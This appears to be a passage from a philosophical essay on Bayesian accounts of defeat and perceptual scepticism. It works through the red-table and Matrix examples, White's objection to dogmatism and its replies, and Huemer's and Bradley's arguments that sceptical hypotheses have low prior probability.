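On this definition, defeat comes in degrees. If belief requires some minimum probability, as Dutant and Littlejohn suppose when they set out this approach, a partial defeater becomes a full one when it lowers the probability of H below that minimum.

Some apparent defeaters also do not meet the definition. In an example of Dutant and Littlejohn's, you have memorised a phone book with a thousand entries and are 95 per cent confident of each. You then learn that the book contains exactly one mistake. You were expecting about fifty, so your confidence in each entry should rise to 99.9 per cent.

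Rebutting and undercutting defeaters both lower the probability of H, so the inequality doesn't distinguish them. Bayes' theorem does, because it separates the prior odds of H from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if it is false. A rebutting defeater lowers the prior odds. It would make H less probable even if you had never had evidence E. An undercutting defeater lowers the likelihood ratio, so E no longer does as much to confirm H. One piece of information can do both. (There are other ways to measure how much E confirms H, and they classify some cases differently.)

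### The red table

McBride (2017), in *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, gives an example in which an undercutting defeater can be made gradually stronger. A table is either red or white, with equal probability. The light is also either red or white, independently of the table's colour. A red table looks red in either light, and a white table looks red only in red light. McBride gives red light a probability of one in three, but the calculation works for any probability r.

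Before you look, there are four possibilities. The table is red in two of them, which have a total probability of 0.5. It is white in red light with probability 0.5r, and white in white light with the remaining 0.5(1 − r). If the table looks red, you can rule out the last possibility. The probability that it is red is then 0.5 divided by 0.5 + 0.5r:

P(red table | looks red) = 1 / (1 + r)

| Probability of red light before you look (r) | Likelihood ratio (1/r) | Credence that the table is red |
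|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.990 |
| 1/9 | 9 | 0.900 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 |

If red light is rare, you can be 99 per cent confident that the table is red. If the light is certainly red, your credence stays at 0.5, where it was before you looked. Your credence falls smoothly between these values as r, the probability that the light is red, rises. Someone who requires a credence of 0.9 for belief would stop believing that the table is red once r passed 1/9. Under Pollock's original definition, only this loss of belief counts as defeat. There would be no defeat at r = 0.11 and complete defeat at r = 0.12, although your credence differs by less than one percentage point between the two.

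The same example shows collaborative defeat in Bayesian terms. With r at 0.01, your credence starts at 0.990. If you learn that nine in ten of the shop's tables are white, a rebutting defeater, it falls to 0.917. If you learn instead that the shop uses red light a tenth of the time, an undercutting defeater, it falls to 0.909. Either defeater alone leaves your credence above 0.9, but both together lower it to 0.526. The first divides the odds by nine and the second divides them by ten, so together they divide them by ninety. These reductions add on a logarithmic scale, so Pollock was right that two such defeaters can combine. But in probability theory any number of independent defeaters can combine this way, whether they rebut or undercut.

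### What kind of defeater the Matrix hypothesis is

The Matrix hypothesis, M, rebuts the belief that there is a table. It also undercuts that belief by explaining the experience without a table. When M is improbable, one of these effects is much larger than the other.

Suppose that before you look, you think a table is as likely to be there as not. You are sure to have the experience of seeing a table if there is one, and ordinary mistakes give you a one in a thousand chance of having it if there isn't. If you are certain that you aren't in a matrix, your prior odds of a table are 1, the likelihood ratio is 1,000, and your credence after looking is 0.999. Now suppose instead that you give the Matrix hypothesis a prior of 0.01, and that the computer would imitate ordinary life, producing the experience half the time. The prior odds of a table barely change, from 1 to 0.98, but the likelihood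 ratio falls from 1,000 to about 92, because being in a matrix is another way to have the experience without a table. Your credence after looking is then 0.989.

Almost all of the loss of confidence therefore comes from undercutting. The rebutting effect becomes obvious only if you come to accept M. Your credence in the table then falls to 0, whereas a pure undercutting defeater could lower it only to the 0.5 you had before you looked.

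In another scenario, a computer feeds you experiences while your body lies in an ordinary room, which is as likely as not to contain a table. This scenario doesn't count against there being a table until you rely on your experience. With the same prior of 0.01, it lowers your credence that there is a table from 0.999 to 0.994, about half as much as M does, because half the time there would be a table anyway. The red light is a defeater of this kind. McBride treats the combination of red light and a white table, which is the counterpart of M, as a small-scale sceptical hypothesis. It entails that the table isn't red and explains why it looks red.

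Probabilities don't capture everything that matters about such cases. Suppose a falling barometer leads you to expect a storm, and you then get the exact air pressure from a weather station. The barometer now adds nothing to your evidence, just as a table's red appearance adds nothing once you know that the light is red. But the barometer is working properly. Low pressure causes both its reading and the storm, and you have learned the pressure more directly. A causal model distinguishes this case from that of the table, which would look red under the red light whatever colour it was.

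Causes also matter in a simple version of Pollock's account that Sturgeon sets out. On this version, you have an undercutting defeater for a visual experience when you have reason to deny that the experience is caused by things being as they appear. Sturgeon thinks this version faces clear counterexamples, but it describes M well. If you are in a matrix, your experience as of a table isn't caused by a table in front of you.

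### Many small scenarios

Several improbable sceptical scenarios can together lower your confidence more than any one of them would alone. Suppose there are ten, at most one of which can be true, and there is no table in any of them. If you give each a credence of 0.01, your credence that one of them is true is 0.1, so your credence in the table can be at most 0.9. Some sceptical scenarios overlap, since a brain in a vat might also be dreaming. The probability that at least one of them is true is then less than the sum of their separate probabilities.

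Pollock's theory gives a very different answer. It requires a diminisher to be an argument that would justify some degree of belief if nothing opposed it. On the theory's scale, a probability of 0.5 or less provides no reason for a conclusion, so a scenario with a probability of 0.01 has a strength of 0 and isn't a diminisher. Ten such scenarios together also have a strength of 0, because the probability that one of them is true is only 0.1. An argument that you are probably in a matrix would be a diminisher, or something stronger.

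The Bayesian answer is better for deciding how confident you should be. If you think there is a one in ten chance that the table isn't there because some sceptical scenario or other is true, you can't sensibly be 99.9 per cent confident that it is there. Pollock's theory is more useful for deciding which conclusions to accept after weighing the arguments for and against them. Someone doing that may reasonably ignore a one in a hundred chance of being in a matrix.

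A sceptic who invents more scenarios doesn't necessarily lower your confidence, even if small scenarios add up, because many supposedly new scenarios are only versions of old ones. If you give the evil demon a credence of 0.001 and the sceptic then describes ten different demons, you can divide the 0.001 among them, and your confidence that there is a table doesn't change. Your confidence has to fall only when a scenario raises your credence that there is no table.

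### Probability of truth and probability of knowledge

Some recent theories define defeat by lowered probability but disagree about what must become less probable. On Simion's account, a defeater is a fact you are in a position to know that makes your belief less probable on your evidence, even if you haven't noticed it. For example, Bill, a sexist scientist, stops listening whenever a woman talks about science, so he misses a female colleague's conclusive evidence that his experiment was flawed. Simion holds that the colleague's testimony still defeats his belief in the result, because he could easily have taken it in.

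If Simion is right, M is a defeater only if it is true and you are in a position to know it. If you aren't in a matrix, M is false and so isn't a defeater. But a fact that makes M more probable could be one, such as the fact that a physicist you trust takes M seriously. If you have always given M a credence of 0.01, it hasn't defeated anything, because your confidence in the table was never higher than it is now, but that credence still limits how confident you can be.

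Dutant and Littlejohn think it is rational to believe something when it is probable enough that you are in a position to know it. On their account, a partial defeater is evidence that lowers this probability. Their view is partly a response to lotteries. You can be more certain that a ticket in a large lottery will lose than that a newspaper has reported a football result correctly, yet many philosophers think you can know the result from the newspaper and can't know that the ticket will lose. So evidence can make a belief more probable and still defeat it. Suppose Agnes thinks she has an eyewitness's evidence of Agatha's guilt, then discovers that her evidence is purely statistical. She may now have stronger grounds for thinking Agatha is guilty, but Dutant and Littlejohn say it is no longer rational for her to believe it.

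The two accounts also differ over sceptical scenarios in which your belief is true. Suppose you give a credence of 0.01 to being a brain in a vat with a real table beside it. This possibility doesn't lower your credence that there is a table, but you wouldn't know about the table if the scenario were true, so the probability that you know there is a table can be at most 0.99. Dutant and Littlejohn would count evidence for this scenario as a partial defeater, but Simion wouldn't.

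Simion objects that evidence of ignorance often has nothing to do with justification. Being unable to find the thermometer is some evidence that you aren't in a position to know that your grandfather has a fever, but it doesn't make you less justified in believing that he has one. If his forehead is burning, it certainly shouldn't make you less confident. Simion's test is the right one for degrees of confidence: a scenario should lower your credence that there is a table only to the extent that it makes it less probable that there is one.

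## Whether experience can count against a sceptical scenario

The ceiling on your confidence in the table would rise if looking at the table could make a sceptical scenario less probable. You might think it obviously can, reasoning that you see a table, that there would be no table if you were in a matrix, and that you are therefore not in a matrix. G. E. Moore reasoned similarly when he held up his hands and inferred that external objects exist. Many people feel that Moore cheated, but philosophers disagree about whether he did and, if so, how.

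### Dogmatism and conservatism

*The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (Pryor 2000) builds a theory of perception, which Pryor calls dogmatism, on Moore's idea that he can know that he has a hand without being able to prove it. According to dogmatism, when it looks to you as if there is a table, you get justification for believing that there is one, and this justification does not rest on your justification for anything else. You don't first need a reason to think that your eyes work or that you are not in a matrix. The experience is enough unless you have a defeater, such as knowledge that someone has drugged you.

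Pryor also thinks it misleading to call the experience your evidence, because that suggests that you notice how things look to you and then argue from a premise about it. On his view, you simply have an experience that represents a table as being there. Similarly, he says, if you have a justified belief that it is cold and wet, you are also justified in believing that it is cold, and you don't have to reason about your own state of mind.

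Most philosophers who think we learn about the world through perception accept that we could be wrong, but the usual view is that you must be able to support your belief without assuming what the sceptic doubts. Pryor drops this requirement. He doesn't expect to persuade a sceptic. His more modest aim is to show that the rest of us can go on trusting perception without contradicting anything else we find obvious.

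Dogmatism fits the way people talk. Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* observes that if someone asks why you think there is an apple on the table, you say that you see it. It would be odd to add that you also have reasons to believe your faculties are reliable. Small children also seem to have justified beliefs about what is in front of them, although they can't yet reflect on their experiences.

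The opposing view, conservatism about perception, holds that an experience supports a belief about the world only if you already have justification for rejecting sceptical scenarios. Wright (2007), in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, motivates this view with the example of seeing a light at night. Whether you should take the light as evidence of a setting full moon or of a parked car's headlight may depend on what you know about the lunar cycle and the position of your bedroom. Conservatives think all perception works this way, so that Moore's experience supports the claim that he has a hand only given the background information that there is a material world and that his senses are a more or less reliable guide to it.

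Conservatives and dogmatists therefore disagree about which justification comes first. Conservatives hold that you must have justification for rejecting the Matrix hypothesis before you can have any for believing that there is a table. Dogmatists hold that your experience can justify the belief about the table first. If it does, and you know that the existence of a table rules out every scenario without one, you are then justified in rejecting those scenarios too.

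### The Bayesian objection

Stewart Cohen thought that this made knowledge too easy. In an example from *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, he tells his son that a table is red, and his son asks how he knows it isn't a white table under a red light. Cohen answers that the table looks red, so it must be red, so it can't be white. This answer is unsatisfying because a white table under a red light would look red too.

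White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, turned the complaint into an argument about probability. Miller, in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, sets it out step by step before answering it. Let H be the proposition that there is a table, and E the proposition that it looks to you as if there is one. Let S be the proposition that there is no table but it looks to you as if there is. S covers every way of being fooled, from a stage prop to the Matrix. The argument then goes as follows:

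1. S cannot be true unless E is true, so learning E eliminates none of the possibilities in which S is true. P(not S | E) is therefore no higher than P(not S).
2. When you look, you learn E. By conditionalization, your new credence in not-S is your old credence in not-S given E.
3. So your new credence in not-S is no higher than your old one.
4. If there is a table, S is false. So your credence in H can never be higher than your credence in not-S.
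5. So your credence in H after you look can be no higher than your credence in not-S was before you looked.

Suppose that before you look, P(S) is 0.001 and P(E) is 0.1. Because S entails E, the probability of S given E is P(S)/P(E), which is 0.01. The experience has made S ten times as probable and lowered your credence in not-S from 0.999 to 0.99. Your credence that there is a table may have been only about 0.1 before you looked. It is now also 0.99, because once you know that it looks as if there is a table, there can only fail to be one if S is true. So the experience is excellent evidence that there is a table, but it is also evidence against not-S, which the existence of the table entails.

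The same calculation works for other values of P(S). Here P(E) is 0.1 throughout:

| P(S) before you look | P(not S) before you look | Credence in the table after you look |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 0.99999 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The last row shows how much the limit in step 5 understates the problem. Someone who is 95 per cent confident beforehand that she won't be fooled ends up with no idea whether there is a table. Your final credence in H is 1 − P(S)/P(E), so it depends on how probable S is relative to E.

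White also has an example in which the result seems right without any algebra. Suppose you go to sleep knowing that someone will draw one of three cards at random and carry out its instructions. One card says to replace your hands with perfect fakes, one says to leave them alone, and one says to remove them and leave the stumps. You wake up, lift an arm and seem to see a hand. Beforehand, your credence that you would not have fake hands was 2/3. You can now eliminate the third card, but the other two are still equally likely, so that credence falls to 1/2. Meanwhile your credence that you have real hands has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. (The same thing happens with McBride's red table. If the light is red a third of the time, your credence that you are not facing a white table in red light falls from 5/6 to 3/4 when the table looks red.)

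### What the objection shows and leaves open

Seeming to see a table need not make you more confident that you are in a matrix. Suppose being in a matrix is the only way you could be fooled, and your credence in it is 0.01. Suppose also that the simulation would show you a table one time in ten, as often as the real world would. P(S) is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, and P(E) is 0.1, as before. When you seem to see a table, your credence in S rises to 0.01, but your credence in the Matrix hypothesis stays at 0.01. S was less probable than the Matrix hypothesis before you looked only because you might have been in a matrix and not seemed to see a table.

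Some experiences can count against the Matrix hypothesis. If you think a matrix would show you a table only half as often as the real world would, then seeming to see one lowers your credence that you are in a matrix from 0.01 to about 0.005. But the narrower hypothesis that a matrix is producing this experience becomes ten times as probable, rising from 0.0005 to about 0.005. No experience can count against the hypothesis that a matrix is producing it, and this hypothesis limits your confidence that there is a table.

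The objection therefore implies that looking can make you very confident that there is a table only if it was already very improbable that you would be fooled. White draws the stronger conclusion that the experience justifies your belief only if you have independent justification for rejecting the sceptical alternatives. The arithmetic doesn't establish this. It requires your credence in not-S to be high beforehand, but it doesn't settle whether you need evidence for not-S, or whether your belief that there is a table rests on it.

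Nicholas Silins replies to White, roughly, that something can be necessary for your justification without being part of what it rests on. Whenever your experience justifies you in believing that this is a hand, you also have justification for believing that a hand is a hand and that you exist. But your belief that this is a hand isn't based on either of those claims. Justification for rejecting S might likewise be necessary without being part of what justifies your belief about the hand.

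Moretti finds this unconvincing because nothing comparable in Silins's examples limits your final confidence in the hand. Your credence in H can never rise above your earlier credence in not-S, and we can explain this more simply than by supposing that the first rests on the second, though that seems the most natural explanation. Learning E eliminates only possibilities in which it doesn't look as if there is a table, and S is false in all of those, so not-S loses probability whether or not your credence in H rests on it. Your credence that there is a table also can't exceed your credence that there is a piece of furniture, but it doesn't follow that you believe in the table because you first believed in the furniture.

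So Silins's reply still works, although he accepts the limit on your confidence. Jackson, in *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge*, likewise thinks the real dispute is about epistemic priority, meaning which of the two beliefs must be justified first. He objects that White confuses this with the separate puzzle about knowing that a lottery ticket will lose. A dogmatist who takes this view can accept every number in the table above and still deny that you need evidence against the Matrix hypothesis before you may trust your eyes. But she must still explain why it is reasonable to start with such a low credence in S.

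### Changing the rules of probability

Other dogmatists also want your experience to give you a reason to reject S, which seems impossible if the experience makes S more probable.

Peter Kung questions the assumption that evidence supports a claim only if it raises the claim's probability. Suppose you know nothing about a card game you are about to play, and give yourself an even chance of winning. You then learn the rules and work out that your chance is exactly even. Your credence is 0.5 both times, but you have a good reason for it only after learning the rules. Kung argues that if learning the rules can give you a reason without changing your credence, then seeing the table could give you a reason to reject S even though it slightly lowers your credence in not-S.

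This seems right about reasons, since a credence doesn't show how much information lies behind it. But it doesn't help us decide how confident to be, because Kung leaves the calculation unchanged. The reply also covers only people who have no information about S. Moretti reports that Kung and Pryor both suppose we are in this position when we argue with a sceptic, and that both allow that knowing the objective chance of the scenario would change things. In White's card example you know the chances, and the experience plainly gives you no reason to think that your hands are real rather than fake.

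Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, take a more radical approach. The objection assumes that if S becomes more probable, not-S must become less probable, because their probabilities always add up to 1. This holds in classical logic, where either S or not-S must be true. Intuitionistic logic doesn't guarantee that every claim of the form "p or not p" is true, so a theory of probability based on it allows the probabilities of S and not-S to add up to less than 1. If learning E reduces the shortfall, S and not-S can both become more probable. For example, each might rise from 1/3 to 1/2, reducing the shortfall from 1/3 to 0.

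Jehle and Weatherson argue that saving a theory of perception doesn't require giving up classical logic, which few people would do. They argue that if you are even slightly unsure which logic is correct, your credences should be a mixture of those you would have under each logic, and they prove that such a mixture follows the intuitionistic rules. Even someone who is nearly certain of classical logic can therefore have credences on which seeming to see a table supports not-S. The objection works only if rationality requires complete certainty in classical logic, a requirement they call "wildly implausible".

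Martin Smith has an effective answer to this. Jehle and Weatherson's reply requires you to doubt some very particular sentences, and general doubts about logic are not enough. You can doubt that "either I am wearing socks or I am not" is true purely because of its form and still be certain that it is true. For the reply to work, you must suspect that there may be no fact of the matter about whether S is true, and hold that seeming to see a table makes it more probable that there is such a fact. Worst of all, you can't be certain that either it looks to you as if there is a table or it doesn't. Perhaps you could doubt this when something is on the borderline between looking like a table and looking like a stool, but the objection applies just as well when something clearly looks like a table.

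Smith also denies that the problem has much to do with Bayesianism. Someone who fears that she is in a simulation, with a simulated table in the next room, would hardly be relieved to open the door and seem to see a table. She doesn't need Bayes' theorem to understand why. If a new theory of probability implied that she should be relieved, that would be a reason to reject the theory.

### Questioning what you learn from looking

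Step 2 of the objection assumes that when you look, you learn only that it looks as if there is a table. A dogmatist can deny this without changing any rule of probability.

Moretti distinguishes the experience of a table from the belief that you are having that experience. The belief is about you, and S entails that it is true, so it makes sense that the belief should raise your credence in S. But the experience represents a table as being there, which is incompatible with S, so it would be strange if the experience on its own made S more probable. White thinks that if you should become less confident of not-S when you notice how things look, you should also become less confident when you have the same experience without noticing. Moretti sees no reason for a dogmatist to accept this, because conditionalization governs what you do with new beliefs, and an experience is not a belief.

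The difficulty arises when you do notice how things look to you. Moretti imagines a square room with two red walls and two white ones. A hidden red light makes one of the white walls, the trick wall, look red. You face a wall at random with your eyes shut, so your credence that it isn't the trick wall is 3/4. You open your eyes and the wall looks red. On the dogmatist's account, you are at first justified in fully believing that it is red, and so that it isn't the trick wall. But once you reflect that it looks red to you, you should be only 2/3 confident of either claim, because three of the walls would look red and only two of them are.

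Moretti accepts that the reflective answer should take precedence. Suppose an almost infallible oracle had told you in advance that the wall would look red. You would already have worked out the figure of 2/3, and it seems clear that seeing the wall shouldn't change it. But anyone wondering about the Matrix can reflect on her own experience. If the result of reflection always overrides the justification the experience gave her, that justification is useless to her against the sceptic.

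Moretti thinks the dogmatist can avoid the objection only if there is no way to determine how probable a sceptical scenario was beforehand. In that case, no one can do the reflective calculation that would override the experience. If we can assign such a probability, for example by asking how well the scenario explains things, then dogmatism probably has no force against the sceptic. Moretti's reply therefore doesn't help someone who already gives the Matrix hypothesis a credence of 0.01 on reflection, and it accounts for a toddler's justification better than for hers.

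Miller has a reply that would help her. Conditionalization is a rule for adjusting your other credences once one of them has changed. It doesn't determine which credence an experience should change first, because the experience isn't itself a credence. Someone who thinks we infer that there is a table from how things look will naturally start with their credence in E. A dogmatist thinks the experience directly justifies believing that there is a table, and should therefore start by raising their credence in H. This lowers their credence in S, since H and S are incompatible. White anticipated something like this and objected that you learn E as well. But if you learn both, S is still false, so the objection doesn't affect Miller's reply.

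The reply has to allow for later doubts. If you learned H by ordinary conditionalization, your credence in it would be stuck at 1, even if a very reliable source then told you that you were a brain in a vat. Miller therefore adopts a more general rule from Richard Jeffrey, which applies when an experience changes your credence in some proposition B without making you certain of it:

new P(A) = old P(A | B) × new P(B) + old P(A | not B) × new P(not B)

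This rule doesn't remove the limit by itself. If the experience changes only your credence in E, you still can't end up more confident that there is a table than you were that S is false. The limit disappears only when the experience directly changes your credence in H.

Suppose that P(S) is 0.001 before you look, as in the first example, and that the experience makes you certain of E and raises your credence in H directly to 0.9999. Your credence in S then falls to 0.0001, a tenth of what it was, whereas on White's calculation it would rise tenfold. In the version of the example where only a matrix could fool you, your credence in the Matrix hypothesis falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, even though you thought a matrix would show you a table just as often as the real world would.

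Miller isn't committed to the figure of 0.9999. He accepts that your earlier beliefs can limit how far an experience should raise your credence in H, but he thinks this happens outside the formal model and doesn't explain how. David Christensen had already complained that leaving such effects outside the model makes Bayesianism much less useful as an explanation. The complaint is serious here, because how far seeming to see a table should convince you depends on how probable you already thought the Matrix was, and White calculates this effect while Miller doesn't. Miller does show that dogmatism and Bayesianism are consistent, but someone who wants to know how confident to be that there is a table should still use White's figure.

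### Evidence that includes the table

Some philosophers think the objection underestimates your evidence. Disjunctivists hold that seeing a table and having a perfect hallucination of one are different kinds of mental state, even if you can't tell them apart. If so, the two states might give you different evidence.

Schroeder (2017), in *Perceptual Reasons and Defeat*, compares two versions of this idea with what he calls the classical theory, on which your evidence is only that things look a certain way. On Timothy Williamson's version, your evidence is what you know, and seeing that something is so is a way of knowing it. So when you see that there is a table, your evidence includes the fact that there is a table. On the other version, which Schroeder takes from a reading of John McDowell, your evidence is that you see that there is a table. You can't see that there is a table unless there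 is one, so your evidence entails H on both versions. Given that evidence, H has probability 1 and S has probability 0.

If this is right, your credence of 0.99 was a mistake, at least if you really see a table. Schroeder points out that the classical theory's assumption matters a great deal, because sceptical scenarios are consistent with all your perceptual evidence only if that evidence entails nothing about the world outside you. A disjunctivist can agree that you might have been a brain in a vat but deny that your evidence leaves open the possibility that you are one.

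Counting such facts as evidence has some independent support. Kelly, in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, agrees with Williamson that the standard examples of evidence, in science and elsewhere, include publicly known facts about the external world. A geologist, for example, cites the fossil rather than how it looked to her. Another of Cohen's examples, the new evil demon problem, raises a difficulty for this view. Suppose a demon's victim has exactly the experiences you are having now. She seems just as reasonable as you are in believing that there is a table. But on Williamson's view her evidence is much worse than yours, because you know that there is a table and she doesn't.

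Views of this kind also have trouble with misleading doubts. Schroeder's example is Roberta, who seems to see something red. If she is wearing rose-coloured glasses, she can't see that it is red, so Williamson and McDowell can easily explain why she doesn't know that it is. Suppose instead that her eyes are working normally and her glasses are clear, but she has good reason to believe, wrongly, that they are rose-coloured. She still sees that the thing is red, and her evidence still entails that it is, yet it seems unreasonable for her to believe it. One response is that Roberta knows the thing is red, although it is reasonable for her to think she probably doesn't. Another is that nobody can know something while reasonably believing that they don't know it.

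Neither response leaves much room for a partial defeater. Suppose you see a table and give the Matrix hypothesis a credence of 0.01. On the first response, your evidence fully supports the belief that there is a table, though you remain a little unsure whether you have that evidence. On the second, you keep your knowledge and your evidence because you don't believe that you lack knowledge. In both cases, the Matrix hypothesis doesn't reduce your evidence's support for the belief, but you can't tell this by reflection because you would take yourself to have the same evidence if you were in a matrix.

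Before you look, you might plan to be certain that there is a table if you see one, and less confident if you only seem to see one. You couldn't carry out this plan, because in a matrix you would think you were seeing a table and be certain anyway. A plan you can carry out must give the same credence in both cases. If your credence in being in a matrix is 0.01, and a matrix would show you tables as often as the real world does, you should expect a credence of 0.99 that there is a table to be the most accurate.

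Williamson would reply that no theory of evidence lets people always tell what their evidence is, since they can be wrong even about how things look to them. That is true, but people are only occasionally wrong about how things look, whereas people in a matrix would be wrong every time they thought they saw a table. So the sceptical scenario should still reduce your confidence, even if these views make the reduction harder to see. The views are a better answer to a sceptic who says that you don't know there is a table, because someone who sees the table may have conclusive evidence for it even if she can't tell that she does.

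## Why a sceptical scenario might be improbable to begin with

On White's calculation, you can be very confident there is a table only if you already thought it very improbable that you would be fooled. The figures of 0.01 and one in a billion for the Matrix hypothesis were only examples. Someone who wants to defend a real figure needs a reason to think the hypothesis was improbable before they looked at the table.

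Many philosophers have hoped to show that sceptical scenarios are improbable by using inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whichever hypothesis would best explain your evidence. A doctor uses it when she diagnoses measles from a fever and a rash. Similarly, if you seem to see a table every time you come into the room, a good explanation is that the table has been there all along. *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism* (Bradley 2021) traces this answer to scepticism back to John Locke and lists Russell and A. J. Ayer among its later defenders. But a computer programmed to produce exactly your experiences would explain them too, so defenders of this answer have to say why that explanation is worse.

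### Broad and narrow hypotheses

In *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, Huemer (2016) argues that the brain-in-a-vat scenario explains ordinary experience very badly. His argument applies equally to a matrix. He accepts that the scenario has a probability above zero, a point he calls "boring". He is arguing against sceptics who think we have no good reason to reject it.

Huemer's broad hypothesis is that your brain is in a vat and scientists are stimulating it with a computer, which could give you any experiences at all. The narrow hypothesis adds that these experiences are like those of a normal human being. A sceptic who claims that the scenario predicts your experiences must mean the narrow hypothesis, because the broad one predicts almost nothing.

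Huemer illustrates this with random pictures. He had a computer generate 200 pictures, each a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, choosing the colour of each point at random from 16.7 million. The computer could in theory have produced a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, but all the pictures looked like static. Nearly all the sequences of experiences that a brain could have would be just as meaningless. Under the principle of indifference, possibilities are equally probable when there is no reason to favour any of them. If you apply this principle to the sequences, the probability that a brain in a vat would seem to see lasting objects, such as a table that is still there when you look back, is practically zero.

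A sceptic can object that scientists wouldn't choose experiences at random, so Huemer also considers what the scientists might be like. They might want to simulate ordinary life in a society more primitive than their own, or they might want to give the brain intense pleasure, make it see purple, amuse it, improve its morals or show it their own future. Their equipment would have to be so good that the brain never noticed a delay, a breakdown or an unfinished part of the virtual world. They would also have to write perhaps billions of lines of code without a noticeable bug. Huemer concludes that only a tiny proportion of possible scientists would produce experiences like yours, though he gives no figure.

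The points about equipment and skill are weaker than they look. Anyone who can keep a brain alive in a vat and make it see anything at all is far ahead of us, so what we can program is a poor guide to what they can. The point about purposes is stronger, because great technical skill wouldn't make anyone want to simulate a trip to the supermarket.

### Paying for the details

The sceptic can retreat to the narrow hypothesis, which predicts coherent experience with certainty. But this hypothesis is the broad one plus the claim that your experience is coherent, so its prior has to be lower:

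P(narrow) = P(broad) × P(coherent experience | broad)

Suppose the broad hypothesis and the real-world hypothesis each have a prior of 0.5. Suppose also that coherent experience has a probability of one in a million under the broad hypothesis and is certain under the real-world hypothesis. The narrow hypothesis then has a prior of one in two million.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood |
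|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Broad vat | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |
| Narrow vat | 0.0000005 | 1 | 0.0000005 |

Once you learn that your experience is coherent, your credence in each vat hypothesis should be about one in a million. The two credences must be equal because, given coherent experience, the broad hypothesis can be true only if the narrow one is. Your credence in the broad hypothesis has fallen from 0.5, while your credence in the narrow one has doubled. The increase fits White's point that no experience can count against a hypothesis that entails it. The narrow hypothesis is still improbable because it was improbable to begin with.

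In *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, an online exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan about Huemer's textbook of the same name, Huemer says that an added detail that raises a hypothesis's likelihood lowers its prior by at least the same ratio. The prior falls by more if the detail includes something the evidence doesn't require, for example that the scientists are all left-handed.

In his rejoinder in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, Caplan agrees that the narrow hypothesis has a lower prior than the broad one, but asks why the narrow one's prior should be low. He points out that in fiction, people mainly use brains in vats to simulate reality. Fiction is a poor guide here, because a film about a brain that experiences only purple would attract few viewers. But his question is a good one. If half of all such scientists would simulate an ordinary life, the likelihood in the table is 0.5 instead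 of one in a million, and your credence that you are a brain in a vat should be one in three. If one in a hundred would, your credence should be about 0.01.

Caplan thinks that everything depends on giving the real-world hypothesis a high prior. That is true if the likelihood is anywhere near 0.5, but the priors matter much less if it is one in a million. Even someone who starts 99 per cent confident of the broad vat hypothesis should then end up giving it a credence of about one in ten thousand.

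So much depends on a number that Huemer doesn't provide. The astronomically small probabilities come from treating all sequences of experience as equally probable, which he says is not how to apply the principle of indifference. He thinks we should apply it to the scientists' characteristics, because these would explain the experiences. This approach is more sensible, but it could easily give a probability closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million.

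### Comparing like with like

The real-world hypothesis doesn't predict the details of your experience either. In a real world, you might have lived on Mars or been an octopus. The physical world might even have been so chaotic that a perfectly accurate view of it would have looked like static.

Huemer accepts all of this, but replies that we should compare how well the two hypotheses explain the same broad features of experience, given the same broad assumptions. To explain why experience is coherent, the real-world hypothesis has to include lasting objects that obey laws of nature. The vat hypothesis has to include them too, since vats and computers are such objects. Given such objects, you should expect coherent experience if you are perceiving the ones around you. If you are a brain in a vat, your experiences don't correspond to those objects, so you have no such reason to expect coherent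 experience.

This reply works well for the coherence of experience and the absence of glitches, which are almost certain in a real world of lasting objects. It works less well for another of Huemer's points, that your life is too dull to be a likely choice for a simulation. He suggests that if our lives were as enjoyable or beautiful as possible, we would have some evidence that we were in vats. That seems right, but a dull life in the early twenty-first century is fairly specific, so the broad real-world hypothesis doesn't make it very probable. Its dullness is evidence against the vat hypothesis only to the extent that real lives are dull more often than simulated ones would be.

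Huemer thinks sceptical scenarios have the same weakness as some bad explanations outside philosophy. Suppose that in 1787, someone had rejected Newton's theory of gravity because God might be pushing the planets along the paths Kepler described. God could equally have pushed them along any other paths, or along Kepler's paths until 1 January and different ones afterwards, so the suggestion gives almost no reason to expect what astronomers saw. Copernicus's theory, by contrast, explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, and if they never did, that would have been evidence against it.

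By the same standard, Huemer would take seriously a hypothesis about the source of our experiences that could explain only experiences like ours, though he would regard it as a new scientific theory rather than a sceptical one. A sceptic might also find independent evidence that people with enough computing power would simulate lives like ours, which is roughly the starting point of Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. Such evidence would make ordinary experience more likely on the broad sceptical hypothesis without lowering that hypothesis's prior probability, because the sceptic would no longer have to stipulate that the simulated lives are like ours.

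### Whether simplicity helps

Bradley defines the real-world hypothesis and its sceptical rival so that each entails every detail of your experience. Both therefore have a likelihood of 1, and only their priors can make one more probable than the other. He assumes that reason places some limits on priors, since someone with strange enough priors can end up believing anything, whatever the evidence. Russell complained that without such limits, our only criticism of a lunatic who thinks he is a poached egg would be that he is in a minority.

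Bradley allows the opponent of scepticism a weak principle of indifference, which requires only that the probabilities be roughly equal. He then tests two arguments for preferring simple theories, both from an earlier article by Huemer.

According to the bounded asymmetry argument, there is a simplest theory of anything but no most complicated one, since you can always add something more. The probabilities of all the theories must add up to 1, so they must eventually dwindle as the theories become more complicated. They could in principle peak at, say, the seventeenth simplest theory, but that would be arbitrary, and the only natural place for the peak is at the simplest.

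Bradley applies this to scepticism by arranging possible worlds in levels. At Level 1, nobody ever builds a realistic simulation. At Level 2, one scientist does. At Level 3, the simulated people build a simulation of their own, and so on without end. (The levels could also be made of dreams within dreams, or of demons deceived by greater demons.) Level 1 should get the highest prior, and if the only deceived people are in simulations, nobody at Level 1 is deceived. The real-world hypothesis is therefore more probable than any particular simulation hypothesis.

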